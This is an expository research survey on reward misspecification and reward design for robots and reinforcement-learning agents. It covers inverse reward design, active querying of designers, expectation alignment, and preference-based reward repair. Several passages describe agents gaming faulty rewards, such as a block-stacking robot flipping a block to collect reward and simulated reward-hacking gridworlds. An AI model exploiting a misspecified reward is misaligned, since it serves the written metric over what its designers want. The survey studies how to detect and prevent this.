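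Some of the nine interviewees also believed that the agent on the lake was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward contained nothing about safety. Falling into a hole ends the run before the agent can earn anything, so an agent rewarded only for reaching the exit will learn to avoid holes anyway. An observer can tell it from an agent that is also rewarded for safety only if a dangerous shortcut becomes worthwhile.

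The same thing happened with the medication robot, even though participants had read a description of its reward beforehand. The robot earned reward for bringing the box closer to the target and a large bonus for delivering it, but some participants said its goals included placing the box safely for the patient or learning to control the force of its pushes. Hilpert and colleagues don't report how many people gave such answers, and asking what goals a robot has may encourage people to come up with some. One researcher did most of the coding, though colleagues reviewed the categories. The study therefore shows that people read goals into a robot's behaviour, but not how often they get them wrong.

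A robot's movements also show little about what it is uncertain of, which is one reason some researchers build robots that report their uncertainty to the person teaching them.

### Noticing that the reward is wrong

A viewer who can predict that a robot arm will carry a cup over a laptop knows enough to object. Methods that improve prediction may therefore also help people catch misspecified rewards. The evidence for this is mostly indirect, because the main studies tested whether people could recognise behaviour or choose the better policy.

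The most encouraging results are that critical states helped people distrust the worse driver and that HIGHLIGHTS helped them choose the better Pac-Man player. But the worse driver had the same reward as the better one and had trained for less time. Lack of skill shows up as crashes and missed opportunities. A robot with a wrong reward may move skilfully towards the wrong goal, so viewers have to judge its goal separately from its skill.

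The observer study suggests that people find this hard. Someone who assumes that a robot is trying to be safe will interpret a run without accidents as confirmation. But Hilpert and colleagues' participants never saw a robot whose reward conflicted with the goals they had in mind, so the study can't show whether they would have changed their minds if it had done something plainly unsafe. The Pong result gives some reason to think they would, since people reacted strongly to a wrong action at a critical moment.

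Whether viewers see such an action depends on how the program picks its clips, and the measures of importance rely on Q-values that come from the reward the designer wrote. At the fork in its path, the arm can either cross the laptop or go around. Under the written reward, the direct path returns 9.2 and the detour 8.8, so Amir and Amir's formula gives the fork an importance of 0.4. With the laptop penalty of 1 that the designer should have included, the returns would be 6.2 and 8.8, and the importance 2.6. If a careless movement elsewhere could spill the cup and lose the reward of 10 for arrival, those moments will fill the summary. The viewer would then see five clips of the arm skilfully holding a cup level, and none would show the laptop. She would have to notice that something was missing, and in the Pong study such an absence had no significant effect on people's ratings.

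The same dependence helps when the reward is too high for the wrong behaviour. The block-stacking robot earned its reward by flipping the red block over, so there is a large gap between the best action and the rest just before the flip. That moment would be among the first clips in a summary, and anyone who knew the robot was supposed to stack blocks would see the problem. Importance-based summaries should therefore be better at exposing rewards that designers added by mistake than penalties they forgot.

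Huang and colleagues' method for teaching the objective has a similar limitation. It assumes that the viewer knows which features matter, and its candidates are different weightings of those features. In the worked example, it could choose a laptop run because the laptop was on the list of features, with a weight of zero. If the designer had never thought of laptops, no candidate would include them, so all the candidates would predict the same path over the laptop and there would be no reason to show it. The method can reveal that a car's reward gives too little weight to distance from other vehicles, because distance is already part of that reward.

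Variation theory also has this problem, since someone has to decide which aspect to vary. Generalisation and fusion at least put the robot in situations that nobody chose for a particular reason, so a laptop may turn up by accident. A viewer who is a potential user rather than the designer may also care about things the designer overlooked.

Huang and colleagues ask whether people should trust a policy that performs well but treats the wrong states as critical. They leave the question open, but suspect that such a policy will fail in situations outside its training. A misspecified reward gives people a stronger reason for distrust, because the robot's good record may measure only what the written reward measures.

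A viewer who objects to the robot's behaviour still has to find out what to change. Showing a second policy for contrast could help if that policy comes from a changed reward. A designer who sees the arm's current path next to the path it would take with a laptop penalty of 1 can tell that the reward is responsible and roughly how large a change would fix the path.

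## Treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted

A robot trained on a faulty reward keeps repeating the fault until someone notices it and changes the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, just as other methods treat a demonstration or a push on the arm. The designer chose that reward because it led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. The robot therefore works out which true rewards would have made the written one a good choice there, and it doesn't assume that the written reward is right in other environments.

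In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she rewards it for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. Once in use, the robot comes across lava, which her reward doesn't cover. If it follows the reward as written, it may drive through the lava.

### From the written reward to the true one

Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights she really has in mind, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. A robot that optimises $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ follows trajectories with certain average feature totals, such as the number of steps on grass. Call these totals $\tilde\phi$. The true value of that behaviour is then $w^{*\top}\tilde\phi$, the totals weighted by what Alice really wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she is noisily rational in choosing a reward:

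$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto e^{\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi}$$

Bayes' rule turns this likelihood into a posterior over candidates $w$ for the true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w^{\top}\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \sum_{w'} e^{\beta\, w^{\top}\phi_{w'}}$$

The sum runs over every reward $w'$ that Alice could have written, and $\phi_{w'}$ is the feature totals that $w'$ would have produced in training. With continuous weights, the sum becomes an integral.

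Suppose the robot can cross three cells of grass or take a detour over dirt, and the two paths have the same lengths and rewards as in the laptop example. Alice can write a reward that sends the robot across the grass or one that sends it around. With $\beta = 1$, writing a grass penalty that produces the detour raises the probability that she minds grass from 0.50 to 0.70, just as picking the detour did for the laptop. The size of the penalty doesn't matter as long as the robot takes the detour, because the formula uses only the resulting behaviour.

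The normalising term $\tilde Z(w)$ compares what Alice wrote with what she could have written instead. Adding 5 to a candidate's value for every run leaves its ranking of Alice's options unchanged, but without the normalising term the candidate's probability would rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Dividing by $\tilde Z(w)$ cancels this factor, since every alternative gains the same 5.

This term is also the hardest part to compute, because each reward in the sum requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The other replaces the alternative rewards with all possible trajectories, which turns the problem into inverse reinforcement learning. The robot works out how it would behave under the written reward in training, then treats that behaviour as $\beta$ expert demonstrations, where $\beta$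 is larger when Alice is assumed to be a more reliable designer.

### Lava and the cautious planner

Suppose the robot starts with three equally likely candidates for the weight of lava: −10, 0 and +1. The training environment contains no lava, so the lava total is zero under every reward Alice could have written. The numerator and the normalising term are therefore the same for all three candidates, and each keeps its probability of one third. Alice's reward in effect gives lava a weight of 0, but this doesn't make 0 any more likely to be what she wants.

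The robot still has to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory $\xi$ that does best under the least favourable of them:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(\xi)$$

If the direct path now crosses three cells of lava instead of grass, the returns are as follows.

| Path | Lava at −10 | Lava at 0 | Lava at +1 | Worst case | Average |
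|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, over lava | −20.8 | 9.2 | 12.2 | −20.8 | 0.2 |
| Detour | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

The cautious planner takes the detour. A planner that maximises the average reward across the candidates would too, but only because these three candidate weights have a negative average. If the candidates were −10, 0 and +10, the average weight would be 0, and the averaging planner would cross the lava as if it took the written reward literally, while the cautious planner would still take the detour.

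Worst-case planning can also go wrong because its choice depends on where each candidate reward's scale has its zero. Suppose the robot measures every path relative to the direct one. The direct path then scores 0 under all three candidates, while the detour scores +29.6, −0.4 and −3.4. The detour's worst score is below 0, so the robot takes the direct path through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points and got the best results when the average feature totals from training scored zero. They suspect that this worked because their test maps closely resembled the training maps.

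They also compared taking the worst case once for the whole path with taking it separately at each step. If a path crosses several kinds of unfamiliar terrain, the whole-path version needs a single sampled candidate that penalises all of them. The step-by-step version can use a different candidate for each kind, and it was substantially more robust.

### What the gridworld tests found

The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered the lava. In one version, the robot could recognise lava but had no information about its value, and the cautious robot avoided it.

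Another version modelled reward hacking. Two sensors agreed throughout training, but in the test the first sensor classified some cells as grass while the second classified them as the target. Rewards based on either sensor lead to the same behaviour in training, so the robot can't tell which reward Alice meant. The cautious planner headed for a target on which both sensors agreed.

The harder versions had no lava feature. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on its terrain, and the researchers fitted a linear reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. Many other weightings of the 50 numbers would have led to the same behaviour in training, and some of them penalise lava, so the cautious robot still avoided it. The robot can therefore avoid lava even if the designer forgot about it entirely. The method did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into one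 of the three familiar terrains, because the classifier could label lava as a target and the planner did not receive the raw numbers.

No people took part. In the simple versions, the researchers picked the written reward at random, and in the harder ones they set its values themselves. They also chose the planner after comparing several on the side-effect and reward-hacking versions, so the results may overstate how well it performs.

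### What caution costs, and what it misses

Unfamiliar things can be good. If the new terrain is really worth +1 per cell, the direct path returns 12.2, and the robot loses 3.4 by avoiding it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that avoids a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to using the posterior well.

Moving the caution into training doesn't remove this drawback. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* aims to weaken learning updates where the written reward is probably far from the true one. It measures misalignment as the average absolute gap between the two rewards over the states and actions a policy visits. By that measure, finding gold that the written reward ignores counts against a policy as much as driving into lava that the written reward ignores.

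The robot's caution also depends on which candidate rewards it considers. If the only candidates for lava were 0 and +1, the direct path's worst case would be 9.2, and the robot would cross the lava.

A less obvious gap is that inverse reward design treats an oversight during testing as approval, although it protects against situations the designer didn't test. Suppose a laptop stood on the table while the designer tested the arm, and she overlooked it. The arm carried the cup over the laptop and she accepted the reward. The probability of her accepting that behaviour is 0.07 if her true reward includes a penalty of 1 for each step over the laptop, and 0.60 if she doesn't mind. The probability that she doesn't mind therefore rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

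*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses the corresponding gap in demonstrations. Its model has a separate $\beta$ for each feature, so the robot can treat a demonstration as evidence about the features the person attended to and as almost no evidence about the others. The robot then asks for more demonstrations that target the neglected features.

### Getting more evidence from the designer

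A single reward gives little evidence about trade-offs that never affected the best behaviour in training. One remedy is to collect several rewards, as in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), where the designer writes a separate reward for each environment instead of one that works in all of them. The robot then uses the same kind of inference to combine them. Writing separate rewards took designers 25.7% less time than writing one joint reward, and the resulting behaviour had 43.6% less *regret*, the return a robot loses compared with the best policy under the true reward.

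*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) instead asks the designer to pick the best of a small set of rewards. In its example, Alice sets up an assistant that buys plane tickets. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The assistant's first reward counts only price, so it picks a $6 flight with a stop. Alice adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the job done. The assistant can now infer that the $7 flight is best, but not how she feels about overnight flights, so it offers her two rewards that both ignore stops. One leads to the $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. She would buy neither, but by choosing the reward that leads to the $8 flight, she shows that she dislikes flying overnight.

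The program picks the questions whose answers should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulated tests with 20 features, asking about small sets of rewards led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions. However, the simulated designer made errors at exactly the rate the program assumed. When the researchers gave the simulated designer a true reward with interactions between features but let the program consider only weighted sums, its posterior narrowed and it still chose badly, so a narrow posterior doesn't prove that the robot has found the right reward.

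Asking the designer better questions about a map without lava still reveals nothing about how the robot should treat lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest choosing the environment as well as the question.

### Proposing environments where plausible rewards disagree

*Assisted Robust Reward Design* does this. He and Dragan have the robot look for an environment in which the designer's response would tell it most about the true reward, and then show her what it would do there. She writes a reward that works in the new environment, the robot updates its posterior, and the cycle repeats. For a possible environment $M$, the expected information is

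$$f(M) = H[w] - E\big[\,H[w \mid \text{designer's reward for } M]\,\big]$$

where $H$ is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for two equally likely candidates. In the cup task, suppose the robot considers it equally likely that the designer minds laptops at 1 per step and that she doesn't mind them. Three tables would then be worth these amounts as proposals, with $\beta = 1$:

| Proposed table | Chance she writes a reward for the detour if she minds | If she doesn't mind | Expected information |
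|---|---|---|---|
| No laptop | Same as if she doesn't mind | Same as if she minds | 0 bits |
| Laptop under one step, 10-step detour | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.04 bits |
| Laptop under three steps, 12-step detour | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.25 bits |

The robot proposes the last table. If the current reward has no laptop penalty, the designer sees the arm carry the cup over the laptop and can fix the reward before anyone uses the robot. A search such as RoCUS needs a person to name the behaviour to look for, whereas this method looks for disagreement among plausible rewards.

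He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left-hand lane among other vehicles and traffic cones. The reward weighted six features, including speed, steering effort and distance to other cars. With simulated designers, the method reduced regret in new environments more than proposing random environments or the most crowded ones (p < 0.05). Choosing the most crowded environments worked less well because earlier revisions had usually dealt with the obvious difficulties. One environment the method proposed, a nearly empty road with two other cars, caused a crash.

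Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds with each of the three ways of choosing environments. Nobody knew the experts' true rewards, so the researchers counted how often the resulting cars broke any of seven rules, such as rules against colliding or leaving the road. Cars whose designers had seen the most informative environments had the fewest violations on average. The experts also rated how badly the car drove in each proposed environment, and these ratings favoured choosing the most informative environments over proposing crowded roads. Some of the failures they rated worst, including several near-collisions, broke none of the seven rules, so a search for rule violations would have missed them.

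The study used a simple task and few people, and its measure of success covers only part of good driving. The method also needs a fast planner because it solves one planning problem for every combination of candidate reward and candidate environment. He and Dragan therefore consider running reinforcement learning inside the loop intractable without further work.

The method can only propose environments from a set that someone supplies, so if no simulated table has a laptop on it, the designer will never see one that does. If a proposed environment makes her notice a missing feature, she can add it, and the robot recalculates its posterior from all her earlier rewards with the new feature included.

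*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) instead collects environments from the robot's actual use. The robot stores the places it encounters until it has a batch, then asks the designer which of several rewards works best in each place. It plans cautiously around a new kind of terrain until it has her answers for the next batch. Liampas reports that, in 12 × 12 gridworlds, this method learned the true reward faster and more accurately than earlier methods and adapted quickly to new features.

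### When the designer misunderstands the robot

These methods assume that the designer can judge what the robot will do with her reward, at least in the environments she considers, but she may be wrong. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) starts from what she expects to happen and treats the reward as her attempt to bring it about.

They write an expectation as a limit on how often the robot visits certain states. If $x^\pi(s)$ is the frequency with which policy $\pi$ visits state $s$, with later visits discounted, an expectation about a set of states $S_e$ has the form

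$$\sum_{s \in S_e} x^\pi(s) \;\;\mathcal{O}\;\; k$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is one of $<, >, \le, \ge, =$ and $k$ is a number. For the cup task, the frequency of being above the laptop should equal 0, and the frequency of reaching the destination should exceed 0.

The designer has a model of what the robot can do and an idea of which policies it might choose under a given reward. She accepts a reward if all of those policies meet her expectations in her model. The reward is misspecified if at least one policy that is optimal for the real robot fails to meet one of her expectations. For example, suppose she thought the arm couldn't pass over the laptop, so she accepted a reward that scores that path the same as the detour. That reward is misspecified even if the arm happens to learn the detour.

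Under this definition, a reward can go wrong in three ways: the designer may have false beliefs about the robot or its surroundings, mispredict which policy the robot will choose, or misjudge whether that policy meets her expectations.

Mechergui and Sreedharan use an example to prove that sometimes no reward function is both acceptable to the person and correct for the robot. A robot can press either of two switches. One leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot can't act after reaching either. The supervisor has mixed up the switches, so she accepts only rewards that make the robot press the unsafe one.

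The proof depends on the paper's formalism, in which the robot earns reward for taking an action in a state, not for arriving in one. The robot takes no action in the end states, so all its reward comes from pressing a switch. If the supervisor could give 1 for arriving in the safe state and 0 for arriving in the unsafe one, the problem would disappear. She would expect the robot to press the wrong switch, but it would press the right one and reach the safe state. Similarly, for any task with one goal state and some states to avoid, a reward for the goal and large enough penalties for the forbidden states would work in both models, provided that in each model the robot can reach the goal without visiting a forbidden state.

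The theorem holds, but misunderstandings more often cause trouble by leading people to leave out penalties for things they wrongly believe the robot can't do.

### Questions that recover expectations

Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm handles two kinds of expectations: states the robot must visit and states it must avoid. It assumes that the robot knows the person's model and that the person correctly works out the best policies in that model.

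1. In her model, the program finds the states that no optimal policy visits. She may want the robot to avoid these.
2. It finds the states that every optimal policy visits. She may want the robot to visit these.
3. Using the real model, it looks for a policy that avoids everything on the first list and visits everything on the second. If one exists, the robot follows it without asking anything.
4. Otherwise, the program finds the policy that departs least from the two lists, and asks about the states where it departs: "do I need to avoid s?" or "do I need to visit s'?"
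5. It updates the lists with her answers and tries again, until it finds a policy or establishes that none exists.

The program does this with linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under constraints, using the visiting frequencies as variables.

Suppose a person thinks that the laptop's raised screen blocks the arm, so she writes no laptop penalty. In her model, the best policy is to take the detour. The positions above the laptop go on the first list, and those along the detour go on the second. The real arm could pass over the screen, but it can also follow the detour, so it takes the detour without asking. If a vase that she doesn't know about blocked the detour, the robot would have to ask.

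The researchers tested the algorithm on five kinds of gridworld in which the person's model was slightly wrong, for example about the location of obstacles. A program answered the questions correctly in place of a person. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind and the number of expectations broken by a baseline that the researchers call a modified form of inverse reward design.

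| Gridworld | Grid size | Questions | Time (seconds) | Expectations the baseline broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

If its assumptions hold, the algorithm never violates an expectation. It queries only a small share of the states. An older method that relies on queries about which features it may change solved none of the problems within 30 minutes.

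The assumption that people predict the best policy correctly is a strong one, since many of the experts in the Hungry Thirsty study didn't. Participant P25 presumably expected the agent to eat, but with food nine steps away, the best policy under P25's reward is to drink forever. The algorithm would put the states in which the agent has eaten on its list of things to avoid. It would then find that drinking forever satisfies both lists and approve that policy without asking any questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan's general framework does cover such errors, because it allows the person to predict the wrong policy. In an appendix, they also extend the algorithm to a noisily rational person, who may have a suboptimal policy in mind. This makes the lists longer, which probably means more questions.

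### Does this rule out inverse reward design?

Mechergui and Sreedharan go too far when they conclude that their theorem rules out methods like inverse reward design. Their reason is that these methods look for a single reward that applies in both the intended and the actual environment. But the person who writes the reward never has to approve the one that inverse reward design infers. As Mindermann and colleagues point out, the candidates for the true reward don't have to come from the same set as the rewards she can write. For example, she can reward a switch, and the robot can infer that she cares about an outcome.

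The method depends on using the right environment in the inference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define $\tilde M$ as the setting in which the designer believes the robot will operate, so $\tilde M$ can contain her mistakes. Suppose the supervisor thinks the left switch is safe, when in fact the right one is, and gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left switch. The robot considers two candidates, that she values the safe state at 1 or the unsafe state at 1, and starts from even odds. Using her beliefs and $\beta = 1$, it assigns probability 0.73 to her wanting the safe state. It then plans with the real switches and presses the right switch. If it also used the real switches in the inference, it would assign probability 0.73 to her wanting the unsafe state and press the left switch.

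The objection therefore applies to a robot that assumes its designer understands it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make that assumption in their experiments, where Alice knows exactly how the robot behaves in training. But inverse reward design can handle a designer who misunderstands the robot if the robot knows what she believes. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm also requires the robot to know this.

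Their benchmark also provides little evidence about inverse reward design. To save time, the baseline skips the posterior and gives positive rewards to states on the visit list and negative rewards to those on the avoid list. It has no cautious planner and can't ask questions. Its failures show that the lists alone are not enough to act on.

The two methods also treat human error differently. Inverse reward design allows for a designer who sometimes picks a worse reward, but its model of error leaves out systematic bias, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Expectation Alignment describes a systematic error, a false belief about the robot, but its main algorithm doesn't account for occasional slips.

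*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) makes a simpler assumption, that the written reward is a random approximation which, given the true reward, is independent of the environment. The assumption fails when designers work by trial and error, because they adjust the numbers until the behaviour looks right in the environment at hand. Inverse reward design uses this link between the written reward and the environment to determine which parts of the reward to trust.

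### When the robot doesn't know what the person believes

A robot rarely knows exactly what a person believes. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Expectation Alignment, gives the robot a set of possible models of those beliefs. It focuses on things people don't mention because they seem inevitable. For example, a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum may not know about the metro. She expects to cross the river and pass through the city centre, and she may want to see both, but she doesn't say so because she thinks every route includes them.

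Tulli and colleagues call a state that every successful route passes through a *bottleneck*. The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the models the person might have and checks which of them it can visit on the way to the goal. If it can visit them all, it does so and asks nothing. Otherwise it asks the person about individual bottlenecks, starting with those it can't reach at all, because it would eventually have to ask about them if the remaining answers left a workable route. The bottlenecks depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how probable they are, so the robot can reduce even an infinite set of models to a finite one.

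In 8 × 8 gridworlds, the robot asked an average of 3.2 questions, while a robot that asked about every bottleneck averaged 11.6. The exception was a four-room layout, where both averaged 3.2. The savings were smaller on smaller grids, and on 6 × 6 grids they were at best marginally significant. The preparatory calculations took more than five minutes even for an 8 × 8 grid, so a real kitchen would need approximations. The method also covers only things the person wants the robot to visit. It could learn that the tourist wants to see the river, but not that she wants to avoid a particular street.

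A program answered every question correctly, as in the tests of Expectation Alignment. Tulli and colleagues argue that people can recognise a state they want even if they couldn't have listed it beforehand. They plan to test the method with users, possibly on a robot.

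## Revising a reward function with human comparisons

People who can't say what is wrong with a robot's reward function can often say which of two runs they prefer. In the standard form of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a program learns a reward function from many such judgements. It starts with a neural network that contains no information about the task and adjusts the network until the runs that people preferred get the higher returns. A designer who has already written a reward function can instead use comparisons to check it, or have a program learn only the changes it needs.

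### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

A designer can check a reward function with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the rank correlation between the reward function's ordering of some runs and a person's. The person can rank all the runs or compare only some pairs. The check doesn't require knowing the true reward or training a policy.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, which Booth co-wrote, also allows comparisons between policies whose outcomes vary, and ranks these by their average return. In its example, a car can drive safely (A), stay parked (B), follow a policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time (C), or crash (D). The reward is 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, so C averages 4. A person would probably rank the options A, B, C, D, while ranking by average return gives A, C, B, D. The two rankings agree on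 five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

The coefficient depends only on the order, not on the size of the differences. If the designer changes the crash penalty from 50 to 89, C averages 0.1 and still ranks above B, so the coefficient stays at 0.67. At a penalty of 91, C averages −0.1 and the coefficient rises to 1. This means only that the reward ranks the runs the person compared in the same order she did. It still ranks a car that crashes on 9% of its drives above a parked one.

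Ignoring size also helps by making the coefficient insensitive to changes that don't matter. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, as long as the runs in each comparison have the same distribution of starting states. The proofs cover runs that never end.

The choice of runs matters more than their number. The researchers recommend taking runs from agents partly trained on different rewards, so that the behaviour varies. In Hungry Thirsty, the gridworld from the study of trial-and-error design, scores based on 12 such runs correlated highly with scores based on 1,200. Adding more runs would not help if the fault only appears near a laptop and none of the runs includes one.

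### Does the score help designers?

The 2025 study tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning researchers. From each pair of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, they picked the one that better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 runs. Each researcher did this under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of where the rankings differed.

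| | Reward functions alone | With coefficient | With coefficient and plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the reward that trained better agents | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, on a scale from 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 661 s | 334 s | 393 s |

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* summarises this as 41% higher success and a workload 1.5 times lower, although the drop in workload calculated from the averages is slightly larger. It also reports that 82% of participants preferred having the coefficient. The differences in time were not significant after correction for multiple tests, and they exclude the time needed to rank the runs.

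The researchers used the task metric, the number of steps without hunger, in place of a human domain expert to rank the runs. They then used the same metric to decide which reward had trained better agents. The ranking therefore contained no human mistakes, and the coefficient came close to revealing which reward would be judged better. The study is good evidence that practitioners find one number easier to use than a set of rewards and many video clips, but weaker evidence that the number would lead them to a good reward if a real expert had supplied the ranking.

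The second study, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, was harder and more realistic. Another 11 practitioners tuned eight weights for Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft should land between two flags. One researcher watched 148 pairs of clips and chose the better landing in each. Participants saw 15 of these pairs. Each time they changed the weights, all participants saw the new returns of both runs in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient.

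The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward. Agents landed with at least one leg on the pad in 63% of runs if the participant had seen the coefficient, and in 20% if not (p = 0.042, or about 0.08 in a two-sided test). The control group had five people, and its average of 0.20 has a standard error of 0.20, which is only possible if one person's reward landed the craft nearly every time and the other four almost never did. One more successful participant in that group would have changed the result considerably.

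Participants who saw the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, but they still revised the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times in the control group. Each revision was quick because the program only had to add up rewards over existing clips. Training an agent after each revision would have made the study impractical. Adjusting eight weights 44 times still takes a lot of guesswork, which a program could do instead.

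### Training a reward on the score

Training works by small steps, so a program needs to know whether a slight change in the weights makes the reward slightly better. The coefficient gives no such information, because it changes only when two runs swap places in the ranking. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* therefore replaces it with a smooth approximation, Soft-TAC:

$$\tilde\sigma = E\big[\,y\,\tanh\big(\alpha\,(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2))\big)\big]$$

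Here $G$ is the return of a run, and $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $\tau_1$ and −1 if she preferred $\tau_2$. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply. The program minimises $1 - \tilde\sigma$.

Most RLHF systems instead minimise the *cross-entropy* loss, $-\log P(\text{choice})$, where $P$ comes from the noisily rational model. The two losses differ most on pairs where the reward function strongly favours the run that the person rejected. The table shows how strongly each loss's gradient acts to widen the gap between the preferred run's return and the other's, with $\alpha = \beta = 1$.

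| Preferred return minus other return | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.0002 |
| −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

If the person prefers the detour, the original reward for the cup task has a gap of −0.4, which both losses would correct. At a gap of −5, cross-entropy corrects the reward at nearly full strength, while Soft-TAC barely changes it. Soft-TAC's weak correction is useful if the person made a slip, or if her judgement depended on something that none of the features captures. It could be harmful when a program starts from a written reward with a large error, since the comparisons that expose the error would have little effect.

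Soft-TAC did best in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers kept most of the existing reward and let the program learn only the weight on progress along the track. Cross-entropy lowered this weight from 1.0 to 0.5, because the pairs that it couldn't fit cancelled out the others. Soft-TAC raised it to 7.0, and its cars lapped in 270.7 seconds on average, against 277.7 with cross-entropy and 276.0 with the original reward. However, the 1,429 preferences came from lap times, not from people watching the cars.

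The advantage was less clear when the judgements came from people. In Lunar Lander, rewards trained with Soft-TAC led to landings on the pad in 70% of runs, against 50% for cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Training on the game's own reward led to landings in 100% of runs. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the two losses led to average returns of 1,011 and 991, while training on the true reward led to 2,540.

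The paper also proves two guarantees. First, if the judgements contain no errors and the program can represent a reward that agrees with all of them, the rewards that minimise the loss are exactly those that agree with every judgement. Second, errors don't change the best solution as long as each comparison is more likely to be right than wrong. Both proofs apply in the limit as $\alpha$ goes to infinity, where the smooth curve becomes a step again and provides no gradient for training.

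### Learning only the correction

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR) goes further in keeping what the designer wrote. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, leave the written reward as it is and learn a correction $g$ to add to it:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction is a neural network that assigns a number to each *transition* (a state, an action and the next state). The method also needs a *reference policy*, such as an older controller or a policy that imitates a few demonstrations. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, but it should behave differently enough from the robot to provide a useful contrast.

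1. Train a policy on the current reward, starting with the one the designer wrote.
2. Run this policy and the reference policy several times each.
3. Have a person compare the runs of one policy with the runs of the other.
4. Learn $g$ from all the comparisons so far, add it to the written reward, and return to step 1.

Inverse reward design also starts from a written reward, but unlike PBRR, it needs a set of candidates for the true reward. Since $g$ depends on the whole state, it can penalise something the designer never listed as a feature, provided the state includes it. For example, if the arm's state includes the laptop's position, the program can learn a laptop penalty.

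A comparison shows that the reward is wrong without showing where. Suppose the robot carries the cup over the laptop, the reference policy takes the detour, and the person prefers the detour. The written returns are 9.2 and 8.8. A program could fix the order by raising the reward for the detour or by lowering it for the direct path. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms to the cross-entropy loss to settle this:

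$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_{\text{preferred}})^2$$

$D^+$ contains the pairs that the written reward already ranks the same way the person does, and $D^-$ contains the rest. $g(\tau)$ is the total correction over a run $\tau$. The first added term discourages any correction to pairs in $D^+$. The second discourages correcting the preferred run of each pair in $D^-$, so the program lowers the reward of the other run instead.

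Suppose the person also compares the two paths on a bare table and prefers the direct one, which also scores higher under the written reward. The first term keeps the correction near zero for both bare-table runs. The simplest correction that fits the comparisons on both tables is a large enough penalty on the steps above the laptop.

The second term reflects an assumption that written rewards tend to be too high somewhere. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known cases of reward hacking fit this assumption. A forgotten laptop penalty and P25's reward for staying at the water fit it too. The program weakens both terms as comparisons accumulate, so with enough data it can also raise rewards that are too low.

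### Results with simulated judges

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR on four simulated tasks with known faults in the written reward.

| Task | Fault in the written reward | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Omits the political cost, so restrictions stay high when infections are low | Imitates real governments | 6,241 |
| Insulin for diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment before health | Imitates a few runs of a tuned controller | 1,521 |
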